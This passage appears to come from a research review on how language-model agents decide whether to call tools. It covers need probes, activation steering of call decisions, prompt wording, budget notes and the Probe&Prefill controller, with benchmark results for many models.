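Avoiding a tool is sometimes the right choice. Mistral lost 13 points on the 500 descriptions because it didn't search, but it did better on the GSM-Hard word problems by rarely using the calculator. It called the calculator on 5% of them and scored 0.51, compared with 0.28 when it had to call it every time. Training Mistral to call all tools more often would help with the descriptions but hurt with the word problems.

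GPT-5.5's results on the 314 short factual questions give a rough idea of how confident a model should be before it skips an unreliable tool. Forced search lowered its score from 65% to 57% while correcting 11% of all the answers, so it must have spoiled 19%. In other words, it fixed about 31% of the wrong answers and broke about 29% of the right ones. If those rates held for every question, and p is the model's chance of being right alone, a search would help when

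0.31 × (1 − p) > 0.29 × p,

which means when p is below about 0.52. Above that, the model should answer from memory even if the search is free. The exact figure depends on chance differences between runs and on how current the stored answers were, but a model that is 70% sure could easily be right not to use this search engine.

When a tool fails, answering without it helps only if the model knows the answer. In Sethi and colleagues' tests, the account balances existed only in the tool's records, so after the lookup failed, the right answer was that the balance was unavailable.

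## What the model registers about its own need, and what triggers the call

A rule such as "search when you are less than 52% likely to be right alone" is useful only to an agent that can estimate that likelihood. Zeng and colleagues conclude that models misjudge what they know, while Sun and colleagues conclude in their paper's title that agents already know when to call tools. Their measurements are compatible despite the apparent contradiction, because a model can contain information that has little effect on what it does.

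### How often a model succeeds and how often it calls

Zeng and colleagues measured a model's knowledge without relying on its self-reports. They used the share of correct answers in 1,024 unaided runs of each GSM8K and AIME problem, called avg@1024. They sorted the problems into 11 groups by this share and counted the model's calls in each group when it had a Python interpreter.

They also measured how much the 1,024 answers to a problem disagreed with each other. If p̂(y) is the share of runs that gave the answer y, the disagreement is the Shannon entropy

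H = −Σ p̂(y) log₂ p̂(y).

H is 0 when every run gives the same answer, 1 when the runs split evenly between two answers, and 2 when they split evenly among four.

The number of interpreter calls showed no steady relation to how often a model solved a problem alone. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem on problems it got right alone more than 90% of the time. On problems it got right less than 20% of the time, it often made no call, and Gemini 3 Pro behaved the same way. The interpreter helped Qwen3-8B most on problems it solved alone in 20% to 40% of runs, and Gemini 3 Pro most on problems it solved alone in roughly 10% to 30%.

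The figure of 2.2 is hard to reconcile with the paper's main experiment, in which Qwen3-8B made only 0.56 calls per easy GSM8K problem. Nearly all the problems in both come from GSM8K. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model makes 2.2 calls per GSM8K problem and scores 86.1%, about nine points below its overall score in the main experiment, so the set-up probably differed. The middle groups also contain few problems, and one model had a group of five or fewer. Several models show no steady relation, which makes that finding more believable than any single call rate.

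The missing calls on the hardest problems may not all be mistakes. If a model can't find a method for a competition problem, it has nothing useful to compute in Python. GPT-5.2 scored zero on its four hardest AIME problems with or without the interpreter. But DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 5% to 51% on its ten hardest when it had the interpreter, so it could miss problems it would otherwise solve if it skips a call.

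Zeng and colleagues call the pattern a "knowledge epistemic illusion". They think models underestimate their knowledge when they call needlessly, and hallucinate that they have already solved the problem when they fail to call. But they inferred these beliefs from the calls themselves, and a model could also call out of habit. Their entropy measurements even suggest that a sign of need is available: as unaided success rose, disagreement between the answers fell. A model answering once can't see its other 1,023 answers, of course, so this only shows that its output varies more where it is less reliable. (They later used repeated runs of this kind to train models to call less.)

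### What models say they need

*To Call or Not to Call* asked the model directly about its need, in three wordings: a structured form to fill in, "Do you know the answer?" and "Do you need help?" It compared each reply with the model's real need and with whether the model searched when free to choose.

On the 500 descriptions of people, places and other entities, GPT-OSS-120B judged well whether it needed help, and its searches mostly matched its answers about that need. Llama-3.2-3B searched on every question, whatever it had answered. GPT-5.5 both overestimated and underestimated its need, and sometimes searched after replying that it needed no help. Small changes in the wording of the question about need also changed the replies noticeably, so a model's stated need partly reflects how the experimenter asks.

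Even GPT-OSS-120B, the best case of the three, used search imperfectly. *To Call or Not to Call* gives the counts for a version of the experiment that used Perplexity's search engine. A search is classed as helpful if it moved the answer to a higher band of factual accuracy.

| | Model searched | Model didn't search |
|---|---|---|
| Search helps | 79 | 94 |
| Search doesn't help | 65 | 262 |

The model searched 144 times, and 55% of those searches were on questions where searching improves the answer, compared with the 35% expected from random choice. But it didn't search on 94 of the 173 such questions.

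Knowing exactly when it needed help wouldn't have fixed this. About 350 of the 500 unaided answers fell below the standard. An agent that searched on exactly those questions would have made all 173 useful searches, but only 49% of its searches would have been useful, a lower share than when GPT-OSS-120B chose for itself. For the rest, the model needed help but the search engine didn't provide it.

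### Reading need from inside the model

With an open model, researchers can look at its activations instead of asking it questions. Activations are lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Each layer updates these numbers before the model produces its next token. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict some property from the activations.

Sun and colleagues built their probe in three steps. They labelled each task 1 if the model had failed it without tools and 0 if it had succeeded. They then ran the model on the prompt and saved the activations at the last token of the input, just before the model would start to reply. Finally they fitted a logistic regression,

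p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w gives each number a weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability that the model needs a tool.

For Qwen3-1.7B, h has 59,392 numbers, 2,048 from each of 29 layers, and there were only 900 training tasks. A classifier with so many weights could memorise the training tasks, so Sun and colleagues penalised large weights and tested the probe on 2,250 other tasks.

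AUROC measures how well the probe's scores rank tasks. It is the probability that a randomly chosen task the model failed alone gets a higher score than a randomly chosen task it solved, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two failed tasks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two solved tasks score 0.6 and 0.1, the failed task scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, for an AUROC of 0.75. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.89 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B. With a cutoff to turn scores into yes or no, the probes were right on 85% to 89% of tasks.

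The models' own reports were less useful. Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could do each task without tools, and it gave the same rating to at least 40% of the tasks. In *To Call or Not to Call*, for most of the open models, a probe on the last layer also predicted need more accurately than the models' replies did, and the advantage was largest for the small models.

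### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

The probe's AUROC of 0.96 doesn't show that the model registers its own limits, because the probe might be detecting only how hard the tasks look. When2Tool's hard tasks tend to look hard, and someone who had never used the model could guess that it would fail on them.

Sun and colleagues report the AUROC separately for easy, medium and hard tasks, and it stays between 0.83 and 0.96. A probe that had learned only to tell the three levels apart would score about 0.5 within each, so their probe has learned something more. But each level mixes 15 kinds of task, and recognising the kind would be enough to rank many of the tasks within a level. The easy level, for example, includes both the capital of France and the MD5 hash of "hello", a scrambled code that a model almost certainly gets wrong unless it remembers it.

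Sun and colleagues also trained a second probe on Qwen3-4B to separate easy tasks from hard ones, regardless of whether the model had solved them, and let each probe decide when the model should use a tool. At one setting, the need probe led to 88.5% accuracy with 0.58 calls per task, compared with 85.5% and 0.64 for the difficulty probe. That suggests the model's own record of success adds something beyond task difficulty, although the need probe also had 900 training tasks and the difficulty probe only 600. They accept that the test doesn't rule out surface cues.

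They also trained a probe on only three of the five kinds of task in each category, and it controlled tool use about as well as the probe trained on all five. But they tested it on all five kinds, so the result may look better than it would on the two new kinds alone.

Probes for Qwen3-4B find a weaker signal on questions that nobody wrote to be obviously easy or hard. On six existing sets of factual questions, including TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the probes had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, compared with 0.95 on When2Tool. Each of these probes was trained on half of its question set, usually 250 questions. A shortage of examples can't explain much of the drop, because a When2Tool probe trained on only 225 tasks still reached 0.93. Much of the high score on When2Tool probably comes from how sharply the benchmark separates easy tasks from hard ones.

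*To Call or Not to Call* includes a comparison that could show whether a probe on GPT-OSS-120B's activations detects the model's self-knowledge or only the question's difficulty. The researchers trained T5-large, a much smaller language model, to predict from the question's text alone whether GPT-OSS-120B would need to search. Following its predictions gave a score of 0.71 with 348 searches, while the probe gave 0.78 with 351. But searching on a random 348 questions would also have scored about 0.71, so T5-large had learned nothing useful and the comparison can't settle the question. A better control would train a probe on another large model's activations to predict GPT-OSS-120B's failures. If it worked equally well, the original probe would be measuring how hard a question is for models in general.

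Better labels would help too, since a task the model solves half the time gets its label largely by luck. Using Zeng and colleagues' success rates over 1,024 runs as labels would remove most of that noise and let a probe predict how reliable the model is instead of how one attempt turned out.

### Why usefulness is harder to read

*To Call or Not to Call* trained a second set of probes to predict whether a call would improve the result. These probes improved on the models' own choices only slightly and inconsistently.

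The obvious reason is that usefulness also depends on the tool's reply, which the model doesn't have yet when it decides. Adding the tool's description to the input made results much worse for one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. On 314 short factual questions, the probe without the description triggered a search on 94%, and the model scored 0.74. With the description, it triggered a search on 5%, and the score fell to 0.34.

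Acting on need alone can also lower accuracy when the model is bad at using the tool. When a need probe decided whether Mistral Small 3.1 should use a calculator on GSM-Hard, calculator use rose from 5% of problems to 43%, and the model's score fell from 0.51 to 0.43. The probe may have correctly predicted that Mistral would fail many of those problems alone, but it could not account for Mistral failing them with the calculator too.

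These probes used only the last layer. Sun and colleagues predicted need better by combining every layer (for Qwen3-14B, an AUROC of 0.957 compared with 0.929), so probes that combine layers may also predict usefulness somewhat better.

### One word that flips the decision

A probe shows that a model's activations correlate with failure, but not what causes the model to call a tool. To find the cause, researchers have to change something inside the model and observe the result, as *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* did in October 2026.

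The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a tool for writing files and a request to write the body of a function from a short description, then changed only the verb in the request. The model's first token was the marker that opens a tool call when the verb was "write", "save" or "build", but it began to answer in prose when the verb was "discuss", "explore" or "review". The researchers kept 500 pairs of prompts in which changing the verb changed the model's choice, so the experiment shows how the decision works when the verb determines it, but gives little evidence of how often that happens.

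The swap changes what the user wants. Qwen3-8B is equally able to write the function in both cases, but it needs the tool to save the function. The experiment therefore tests what triggers an action rather than whether the model needs help with a question.

To find where the decision forms, the researchers ran both versions of a prompt. They copied the activations at one layer and one position from the "write" run into the "discuss" run, then let the rest of the network continue. Copying affected the decision at the verb in earlier layers and at the end of the prompt in later ones. At layer 24, copying the activations at the final token made the model call the tool on every "discuss" prompt in the test set.

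They then averaged the difference between the two states over 300 pairs:

μ = average of (h with "write" − h with "discuss").

The result is a single direction in activation space. On the 200 remaining pairs, adding μ to the "discuss" state raised the share of calls from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from the "write" state lowered the share from 100% to 0%. In a related test with a freshly fitted direction, random directions of the same length started a call in 18.7% of cases and stopped one in 2.3%. The same direction, adjusted only in length, also switched calls on and off in every test prompt for web search, database queries and email.

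Its effect was weaker in long tasks. The researchers took customer-service conversations about telecoms from τ²-Bench, a benchmark for agents, with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting μ removed 36.7% of Qwen3-8B's calls, and adding it turned 70.0% of the turns that would have been text into calls. Six other models, each with its own direction, gave varied results. (The conversations for Mistral and Granite were about retail.)

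| Model | Calls removed | Text turns changed to calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.5% | 45.0% |

Random directions changed far fewer decisions, so μ still affects the choice in real conversations. Part of the shortfall may come from pushing too weakly. On requests without an action verb, subtracting μ stopped 35.5% of Granite's calls at normal strength and 88.5% at 1.5 times that strength. A long history of messages and calls may also affect the decision by other routes. All these figures count only the first token of the reply. The researchers didn't check whether the model then chose the right tool, or whether it should have called one.

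### A standing tendency to call

The evidence suggests that the model tends to call by default and that "discuss" suppresses this tendency, rather than "write" creating it.

The researchers replaced the verb with a neutral one, such as "handle" or "consider", and removed parts of the scaffold in turn. The table gives the average probability that Qwen3-8B's first token opens a tool call.

| Scaffold | Neutral verb | "Discuss" and similar |
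|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool schema and format template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Without the tool schema | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Without the format template | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

As expected, calls disappear without the template, because the template specifies the marker. Surprisingly, the last row shows that with only the template in place, the model is almost certain to begin a call even if the user asks for a discussion, and even though the scaffold describes no tool. Adding the schema makes the decision depend on the request. Even with the full scaffold, empty messages and unrelated questions produced no calls, so the tendency to call applies when the user has set a task.

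To see what "discuss" changes, the researchers broke the output of layers 20 to 23 into many separate features, each of which adds a small push to the model's state. Features that were more active for "discuss" accounted for about twice as much of the difference between the two states as features that were more active for "write", and the largest group of them mostly pushed against calling. Switching off just five of the 655,360 features raised the share of calls on "discuss" prompts from 0% to 25.5%, with the wording unchanged. This is good evidence that these five features help suppress calls, but that they account for only part of the effect. The imbalance between "discuss" and "write" features appeared in all seven models, although it was only 1.3 to 1 in Qwen3.5-9B.

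This could explain some over-delegation. If an agent tends to make a call whenever it has a task and a suitable tool, it will use a calculator to add 20 and 20 unless something suppresses the call, and an easy sum may not be enough to do that. This remains a guess because the researchers varied verbs, not difficulty.

### When changing the decision corrects it

Being able to start or stop a call doesn't guarantee being able to fix a bad decision. Li and Li (2026) tested this in their September audit, *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, using When2Call, a benchmark unrelated to When2Tool. In When2Call, an agent can call a tool, answer directly, ask the user for missing details, or decline, so an agent that stops making one mistake can start making another.

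For each common type of mistake, researchers computed a direction meant to correct it. They added the direction only when a probe predicted that the model was about to make that mistake. On Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the probe flagged 200 wrong decisions and 93 right ones.

| Decision before | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (200) | 107 | 93, of which 46 had moved to a different wrong action |
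| Right (93) | 41 | 52 |

The intervention fixed 107 decisions and broke 52, for a net gain of 55. Those 52 were more than half of the right decisions it was applied to, and about a fifth of all the decisions the model had originally got right. Making the probe stricter didn't help much, because the decisions that broke had about the same probe scores as those that survived.

Li and Li illustrate this with an agent that can search for flights, and an intervention that makes it ask a question instead of searching. This corrects the agent if the user forgot to name a departure city. If the user wants a flight's status, which the tool can't provide, the agent should decline, so asking for the flight number swaps one mistake for another. If the user has already given every detail, the question replaces a correct search.

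They then ran a stricter test on three models, with the method and pass marks fixed in advance. It targeted cases where an agent calls a tool when it should decline. Among other conditions, more than half of the changed decisions had to be right, by a margin too large to put down to chance. Qwen3-8B passed, with 38 of 52 changed decisions right. The intervention broke none of the right decisions it touched, but there were only six of these, too few to show that it is safe. Qwen3-4B, with 37 of 64, and Gemma 2 9B, with 17 of 27, didn't pass, though more than half of their changed decisions were right and larger samples might have changed the result. In all three models, the chosen direction did better than all 59 random ones.

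The audit also found that a layer where mistakes are easy to detect can be a poor place to correct them. Across the middle layers, the probe's accuracy stayed roughly level while the effect of intervening dropped sharply. In Mistral-7B, intervening along the computed direction corrected a net 12 decisions, compared with an average of 29 for random directions.

### A signal the decision may not use

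Zeng and colleagues measured tool calls, while Sun and colleagues measured what a classifier can extract from activations. An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a model calls a tool when a total is above zero. The scaffold adds 1 to the total, a request for discussion subtracts 2, and need adds 0.2 if the model would fail alone or subtracts 0.2 if it would succeed.

| Request | Scaffold | Wording | Need | Total | Call? |
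|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 20 and 20 | +1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Multiply two trillion-scale numbers | +1 | 0 | +0.2 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Discuss how to multiply two trillion-scale numbers exactly | +1 | −2 | +0.2 | −0.8 | No |

A probe could detect perfectly (AUROC of 1) when this model needs help, even though that need never changes what the model does. Someone who looked only at its calls would conclude that the model can't tell what it can do alone. Using the probe's output to decide when to call could cut wasted calls without further training of the model, and Sun and colleagues use their probe this way.

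GPT-OSS-120B's searches follow its need to some extent, and an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84 on ordinary questions leaves plenty of room for misjudgement. The phrase "already know" is too strong for a signal that researchers had to extract with a classifier trained on the model's own failures. Outsiders can see only the replies and calls of GPT-5.5 and other closed models, so they can't tell whether a poor decision comes from a missing signal or from the model's failure to use it.

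Researchers could test this directly in open models. Qwen3-14B appears both in Sun and colleagues' experiments and in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, so they could compute the need direction and the call direction in the same network with the same prompts. They could then push the model's state along the need direction and count its calls. If the number of calls barely changed, researchers could read the need signal, but the model would not be using it to decide when to call. If the number changed with the size and direction of the push, the model would be acting on its estimate of need, and its needless calls would be more likely to come from errors in that estimate.

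## Steering the choice without retraining

Developers can change how often a model calls tools without changing its weights. The simplest way is to reword the prompt. They can also have the model first reason about whether to call a tool, or let software outside the model decide. Any of these can reduce the number of calls, but removing only the needless ones is much harder.

### Five instructions

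Sun and colleagues tried five prompts on When2Tool's 2,250 single-question tasks. One requires tool use, and the default neither encourages nor discourages it. A third allows tools "only if necessary", a fourth describes them as expensive and asks the model to use them sparingly, and a fifth forbids them.

To compare the prompts, they divided the change in accuracy by the change in calls per task. On hard tasks, asking Qwen3-4B to use tools sparingly saved 0.48 calls per task but lowered accuracy by 20.3 points, which is about 42 right answers lost for every 100 calls saved. The table gives this measure for three of the prompts, relative to the default and averaged over six models.

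| Instruction | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if necessary | 3.5 | 17.9 | 44.4 |
| Use sparingly | 11.3 | 16.9 | 31.5 |
| Do not use tools | 25.2 | 36.9 | 60.4 |

Under the cost-benefit rule, if a call has a scaled cost of 0.05, saving 100 calls is worth five right answers. By these figures, "use sparingly" would then do more harm than good even on easy tasks. "Only if necessary" saved only 0.09 calls per easy task, so it appears to do little harm there because the models behaved almost as they did with the default prompt.

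Tools help most on hard tasks, so those tasks would lose more accuracy even if a prompt removed calls at random. A good prompt would keep the calls on hard tasks. "Use sparingly" removed fewer calls from hard tasks than from easy ones (0.35 per task, compared with 0.55), but the difference was too small to protect accuracy.

A prompt also needs testing on each new model, because the same wording can raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. Llama-3.3-70B makes 4,377 calls by default, nearly two per task. The prompt "Use sparingly" cut that by 946, and accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.2%. Qwen3-14B makes 2,211 calls by default, about one per task. The same prompt cut that to 1,020, and accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.3%.

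Even an explicit ban in the prompt may not stop a model from calling tools. Qwen3-32B still made 451 calls when the prompt forbade them. A developer who must prevent tool calls should block them in the harness.

### Reasoning about the decision first

Sun and colleagues also told the models to reason about whether they could solve the task directly before answering or calling a tool. This helped the Qwen models somewhat. With this instruction added to the "use sparingly" prompt, Qwen3-14B lost 6.6 right answers per 100 calls saved on easy tasks, down from 14.9, and 34.7 on hard ones, down from 58.4. The instruction worked better with the default prompt, where it reduced Qwen3-14B's calls by 28% and its accuracy by 1.7 points.

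The largest gain came on tasks that chain three questions together. Qwen3-1.7B got 21.2% of these right by default and 55.7% when it reasoned first, and its calls fell from 1,180 to 345. Small models may need the extra text to plan several dependent steps.

The method failed with both Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2% on the single-question tasks and made only two tool calls. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 83.1% to 47.9% and made none. Both models wrote that they were going to use a tool without producing a valid call, so the harness had nothing to run.

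When a model announces a tool call but doesn't make it, the failure is more of format than of judgement, since the model has at least decided to make the call. Llama-3.3-70B did better, at 54.8%, when the prompt asked it to reason first but forbade tools, probably because it then tried to answer. A harness could check for replies that announce a call but don't contain one, and force the call at the next step.

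Even where reasoning works, the user pays for the extra tokens on every task, including easy ones. Reasoning also leads models to skip some calls they need.

### Searching when confidence drops

Another approach bases the decision on a measure of the model's uncertainty instead of its written judgement. Researchers first developed this for search. FLARE, from 2023, has a model draft its next sentence. If the model gave any word in the draft a low probability, the system runs a search and the model rewrites the sentence. This suits long answers, where a model may need a fact halfway through that couldn't be predicted from the question.

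Before the model starts writing, Adaptive-RAG (2024) decides how much searching the question needs. As *To Call or Not to Call* describes it, a small language model, T5-large, sorts questions into three groups: answer directly, search once, or search several times. The training labels for this classifier come from the results of several retrieval systems on six public question sets. Later methods, such as SeaKR (2025), measure uncertainty from the model's internal states, and the need probes in *To Call or Not to Call* extend this idea from search to other tools.

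The T5-large test on GPT-OSS-120B in the previous section used this classifier, retrained to make a yes-or-no choice about searching. For four of the other five open models, its choices also scored no better than the same number of random searches would have. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it scored 0.74 using 297 searches, while 297 random ones would have scored about 0.77. A probe on the model's activations scored 0.81 with 329 searches. The classifier trained on only about 400 questions in each round, so a larger training set might have improved its scores.

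### Probe and prefill

Sun and colleagues built a controller around the need probe described in the previous section. They call it Probe&Prefill, because it reads the model's state and then writes the first words of the model's reply. It has three steps:

1. The harness saves the activations that the probe needs while the model processes the prompt, so this requires no extra run.
2. The probe gives p, its estimate of the probability that the model needs a tool, and the harness compares p with a threshold τ.
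3. If p is below τ, the harness starts the reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts the reply with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there.

Suppose the probe gives a task a p of 0.4. If τ is 0.3, the reply begins by stating that a tool is needed, and if τ is 0.5, it begins by stating that no tool is needed. Raising τ therefore reduces the number of tool calls. The operator can set τ anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas a prompt offers only a few settings. The probe adds less than a millisecond. The model can still ignore the inserted sentence, so it has a chance to correct the probe's mistakes.

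These are the results on the 2,250 single-question tasks with τ at 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy: default → probe | Calls: default → probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% → 88.3% | 2,709 → 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% → 88.5% | 2,118 → 1,309 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% → 92.4% | 2,211 → 1,227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% → 90.1% | 2,404 → 1,155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% → 69.7% | 3,708 → 2,381 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% → 88.3% | 4,377 → 2,871 |

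On average, the method removed 38% of calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Sun and colleagues report that it lost 3.6 correct answers for every 100 calls avoided. On hard tasks it lost 3.4, while the instruction "use sparingly" lost 31.5. With a scaled penalty of 0.05 per call, the method yields a small net gain.

The average depends heavily on Llama-3.3-70B; the other five models lose 3.1 points on average. Llama's improvement has little to do with the probe's decisions. When Sun and colleagues raised τ from 0.1 to 0.9, which should have removed most of Llama's calls, the number of calls fell only from 2,976 to 2,804. Which sentence the model received had little effect on its calls, so having any opening sentence seems to have helped.

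They also tested a stricter version that begins the reply with either the call or the box for the final answer. The threshold then effectively controlled Llama-3.3-70B's choice, but accuracy at τ = 0.5 fell to 56.0%. A model that starts with the answer box can't write out its working first, which may explain much of the drop.

The evidence from the Qwen models is better. With τ at 0.3, both models were more accurate than with their default prompts and made fewer calls. Qwen3-14B scored 94.1% with 1,509 calls, and Qwen3-4B scored 90.4% with 1,707.

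The method can also add missing calls. On the chained tasks, Llama-3.3-70B made only 985 calls by default, although each of the 450 tasks has three steps. With τ at 0.3, it made 1,789 calls, and its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 80.3%.

To measure the probe's contribution, Sun and colleagues kept the inserted sentences but replaced the probe with simpler signals in Qwen3-4B. One was the probability that the model's first token would open a tool call. Another was the probability that the model would answer "No" when asked whether it could solve the task without tools. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 85.6% with the first-token signal, 87.1% with the question and 90.4% with the probe. The probe therefore improved accuracy by about three points over the question, which needs no training.

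### Fewer searches on ordinary questions

Probe&Prefill also reduced searches on existing sets of factual questions, though a prompt did nearly as well on some. Sun and colleagues tested only Qwen3-4B on these sets, with a probe trained on half of each. Searches fell by 6% on Natural Questions, 20% on TriviaQA, and 48% to 56% on the four sets whose questions require several facts. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on Natural Questions, stayed about level on TriviaQA, and rose on the other four.

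They chose the threshold for each set after seeing the test results, which makes the method look better than it is. The gap between the method and prompts is also smaller than the headline figure of 56% suggests. The table gives the results on 250 questions from each of two sets.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy / searches | 2WikiMultihopQA: accuracy / searches |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 26.0% / 802 | 36.4% / 670 |
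| "Tool use is mandatory" | 26.0% / 367 | 36.0% / 312 |
| Probe&Prefill | 28.8% / 404 | 39.2% / 297 |

Telling the model that it had to search halved the number of searches. By default it searched about three times per HotpotQA question, so both methods probably worked mainly by stopping repeated searches. Probe&Prefill's HotpotQA result comes from τ = 0.1, which should send nearly every question to the search engine. The remaining accuracy advantage is 2.8 points, or seven questions out of 250, which could easily be chance.

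### Ranking questions by need

When an agent can make only a limited number of tool calls, the controller in *To Call or Not to Call* scores each question with the paper's last-layer need probe and allows calls on the highest-scoring ones. If it predicts need on fewer questions than the limit allows, it leaves the remaining calls unused.

The table shows scores with calls allowed on at most 40% of questions. In the baseline, the model decides for itself when to make a call until it reaches the limit.

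| Model | 500 descriptions: own choice → ranking | GSM-Hard: own choice → ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.65 → 0.67 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.62 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.74 → 0.78 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.58 → 0.59 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 → 0.75 | 0.51 → 0.43 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.12 → 0.16 |

Ranking helped most models on the descriptions. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, 200 random searches would have scored about 0.74, the same as the model's own first 200, so the extra four points came from choosing better questions. But Mistral never searched by itself, and 200 random searches would also have raised its score to 0.75, so its gain came from searching at all, not from the ranking.

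Mistral's loss on GSM-Hard comes from its trouble with the calculator, described earlier. With a limit of 20%, the score fell only to 0.48. An operator could avoid the problem by first running a sample of tasks with and without the tool, and leaving the controller off if the tool doesn't help.

Errors in the need estimate can also lower the score. Search more than doubles Mistral's score on the 314 short factual questions, from 0.30 to 0.69. When the model decided for itself, it searched on 81% of them and got the full benefit. With no limit on calls, the controller predicted that search was needed on only 47%, and the score fell to 0.51.

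In these tests, the controller could also rank every question before making any calls. An agent that answers questions as they arrive would have to replace the ranking with a threshold, and it would allocate its calls less well when the mix of questions changed.

### Telling the model its budget

A simpler method is to put the budget in the prompt and let the model ration its own calls. *To Call or Not to Call* tried this with an imaginary budget of $10,000 for 500 questions and a price per call that varied between runs. Before each question, the prompt gave the price and the number of questions answered and calls made so far. One version also gave the number of calls remaining.

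When the prompt stated the remaining budget, most models made fewer calls as the price per call rose, but they still went over the limit. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to it, while Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct often exceeded it when calls cost more than $50 each. None of the models controlled their spending when they had to work out the remaining budget themselves. The harness therefore has to enforce the limit.

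Budget messages seem to work better within a single long task. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave web-research agents a short guide to budgeting their tool calls at the start and, after every tool result, a note of how many calls they had used and had left for each tool. The harness stopped the run if any tool's budget ran out.

BrowseComp is a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. With up to 100 calls per tool, the notes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on it from 12.6% to 14.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 12.2% to 14.0%. Scores varied by about a point between runs, so each gain is uncertain, but accuracy rose for all three models on all three benchmarks.

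Liu and colleagues also report that the notes save money, but whether they do depends on what they are compared with. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's averages per BrowseComp question.

| Agent | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without notes | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
| Without notes | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |
| With notes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |

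With a limit of 10, the agent with notes matched the accuracy of an agent with a limit of 100, for 31% less money. But it spent 31% more than an agent without notes at the same limit, partly because it opened nearly twice as many pages. The notes mostly corrected under-delegation. Without them, an agent allowed 100 searches stopped after about 14, because it either considered its answer good enough or was stuck. Liu and colleagues also built a fuller system, BATS, which checks each proposed answer against the question and uses the remaining budget to decide whether to keep following a lead or drop it.

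### Pushing on the activations

Developers with access to a model's weights can add a direction to its activations instead of changing the prompt, as the verb experiments did. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, found such a direction without labels by comparing prompts on which the model was already likely to call a tool with prompts on which it was unlikely to. Adding the direction moved call rates from near 0% to over 90%, but adding it too strongly produced malformed calls. It also raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 29% to 56% on questions about obscure subjects. Almost any search is useful on such questions, so the gain doesn't show that the direction distinguishes useful calls from needless ones.

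An agent often has more options than calling or answering. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether several steering methods could make three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters choose correctly among calling a tool, asking for a missing detail and declining. They compared added directions with a plain written instruction. The first score in each cell is for the right first action. The second also requires a successful tool call once the user supplies the missing detail or a missing tool becomes available.

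| Model | No steering | Written instruction | Best steering method on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0% / 13.0% | 40.5% / 24.5% | 42.0% / 18.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.7% / 2.0% | 41.0% / 20.8% | 29.2% / 4.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.7% / 20.5% | 65.7% / 45.3% | 46.3% / 26.5% |

The written instruction did best in almost every case. The one exception was the first action on Qwen3-8B, where another method scored higher, at 42.0%. But that method completed only 16.3% of the follow-ups, compared with 24.5% for the instruction, which shows why the second score matters. A constant push toward asking questions would make the tool call that has to come next less likely, although Cai and colleagues didn't isolate the cause.

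In longer conversations, with tools that changed a simulated environment, the best steering methods did slightly better than the instruction, but no method got more than 10.5% of the conversations right. These models are small and fairly old, and the low scores partly reflect their general weakness at long tasks.

### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the model | Labels | Where it fails |
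|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | Text only | None | Removes useful calls along with needless ones |
| Reasoning first | Text only | None | Uses extra tokens; some models announce calls they never make |
| Budget notes | Text only, plus control of the harness | None | Models overspend if nothing enforces the limit |
| FLARE | Token probabilities | None | Searches when the model is unsure, even if a search won't help |
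| Adaptive-RAG | Text only | Whether each training question needed a search | The question alone may not reveal what the model knows |
| Probe&Prefill and need ranking | Weights | Whether this model got each training task right alone | Misjudged need, or a tool that makes answers worse |
| Adding a direction | Weights | None for Chen and colleagues; paired good and bad responses for Cai and colleagues | Malformed calls, and poor follow-up after the first action |

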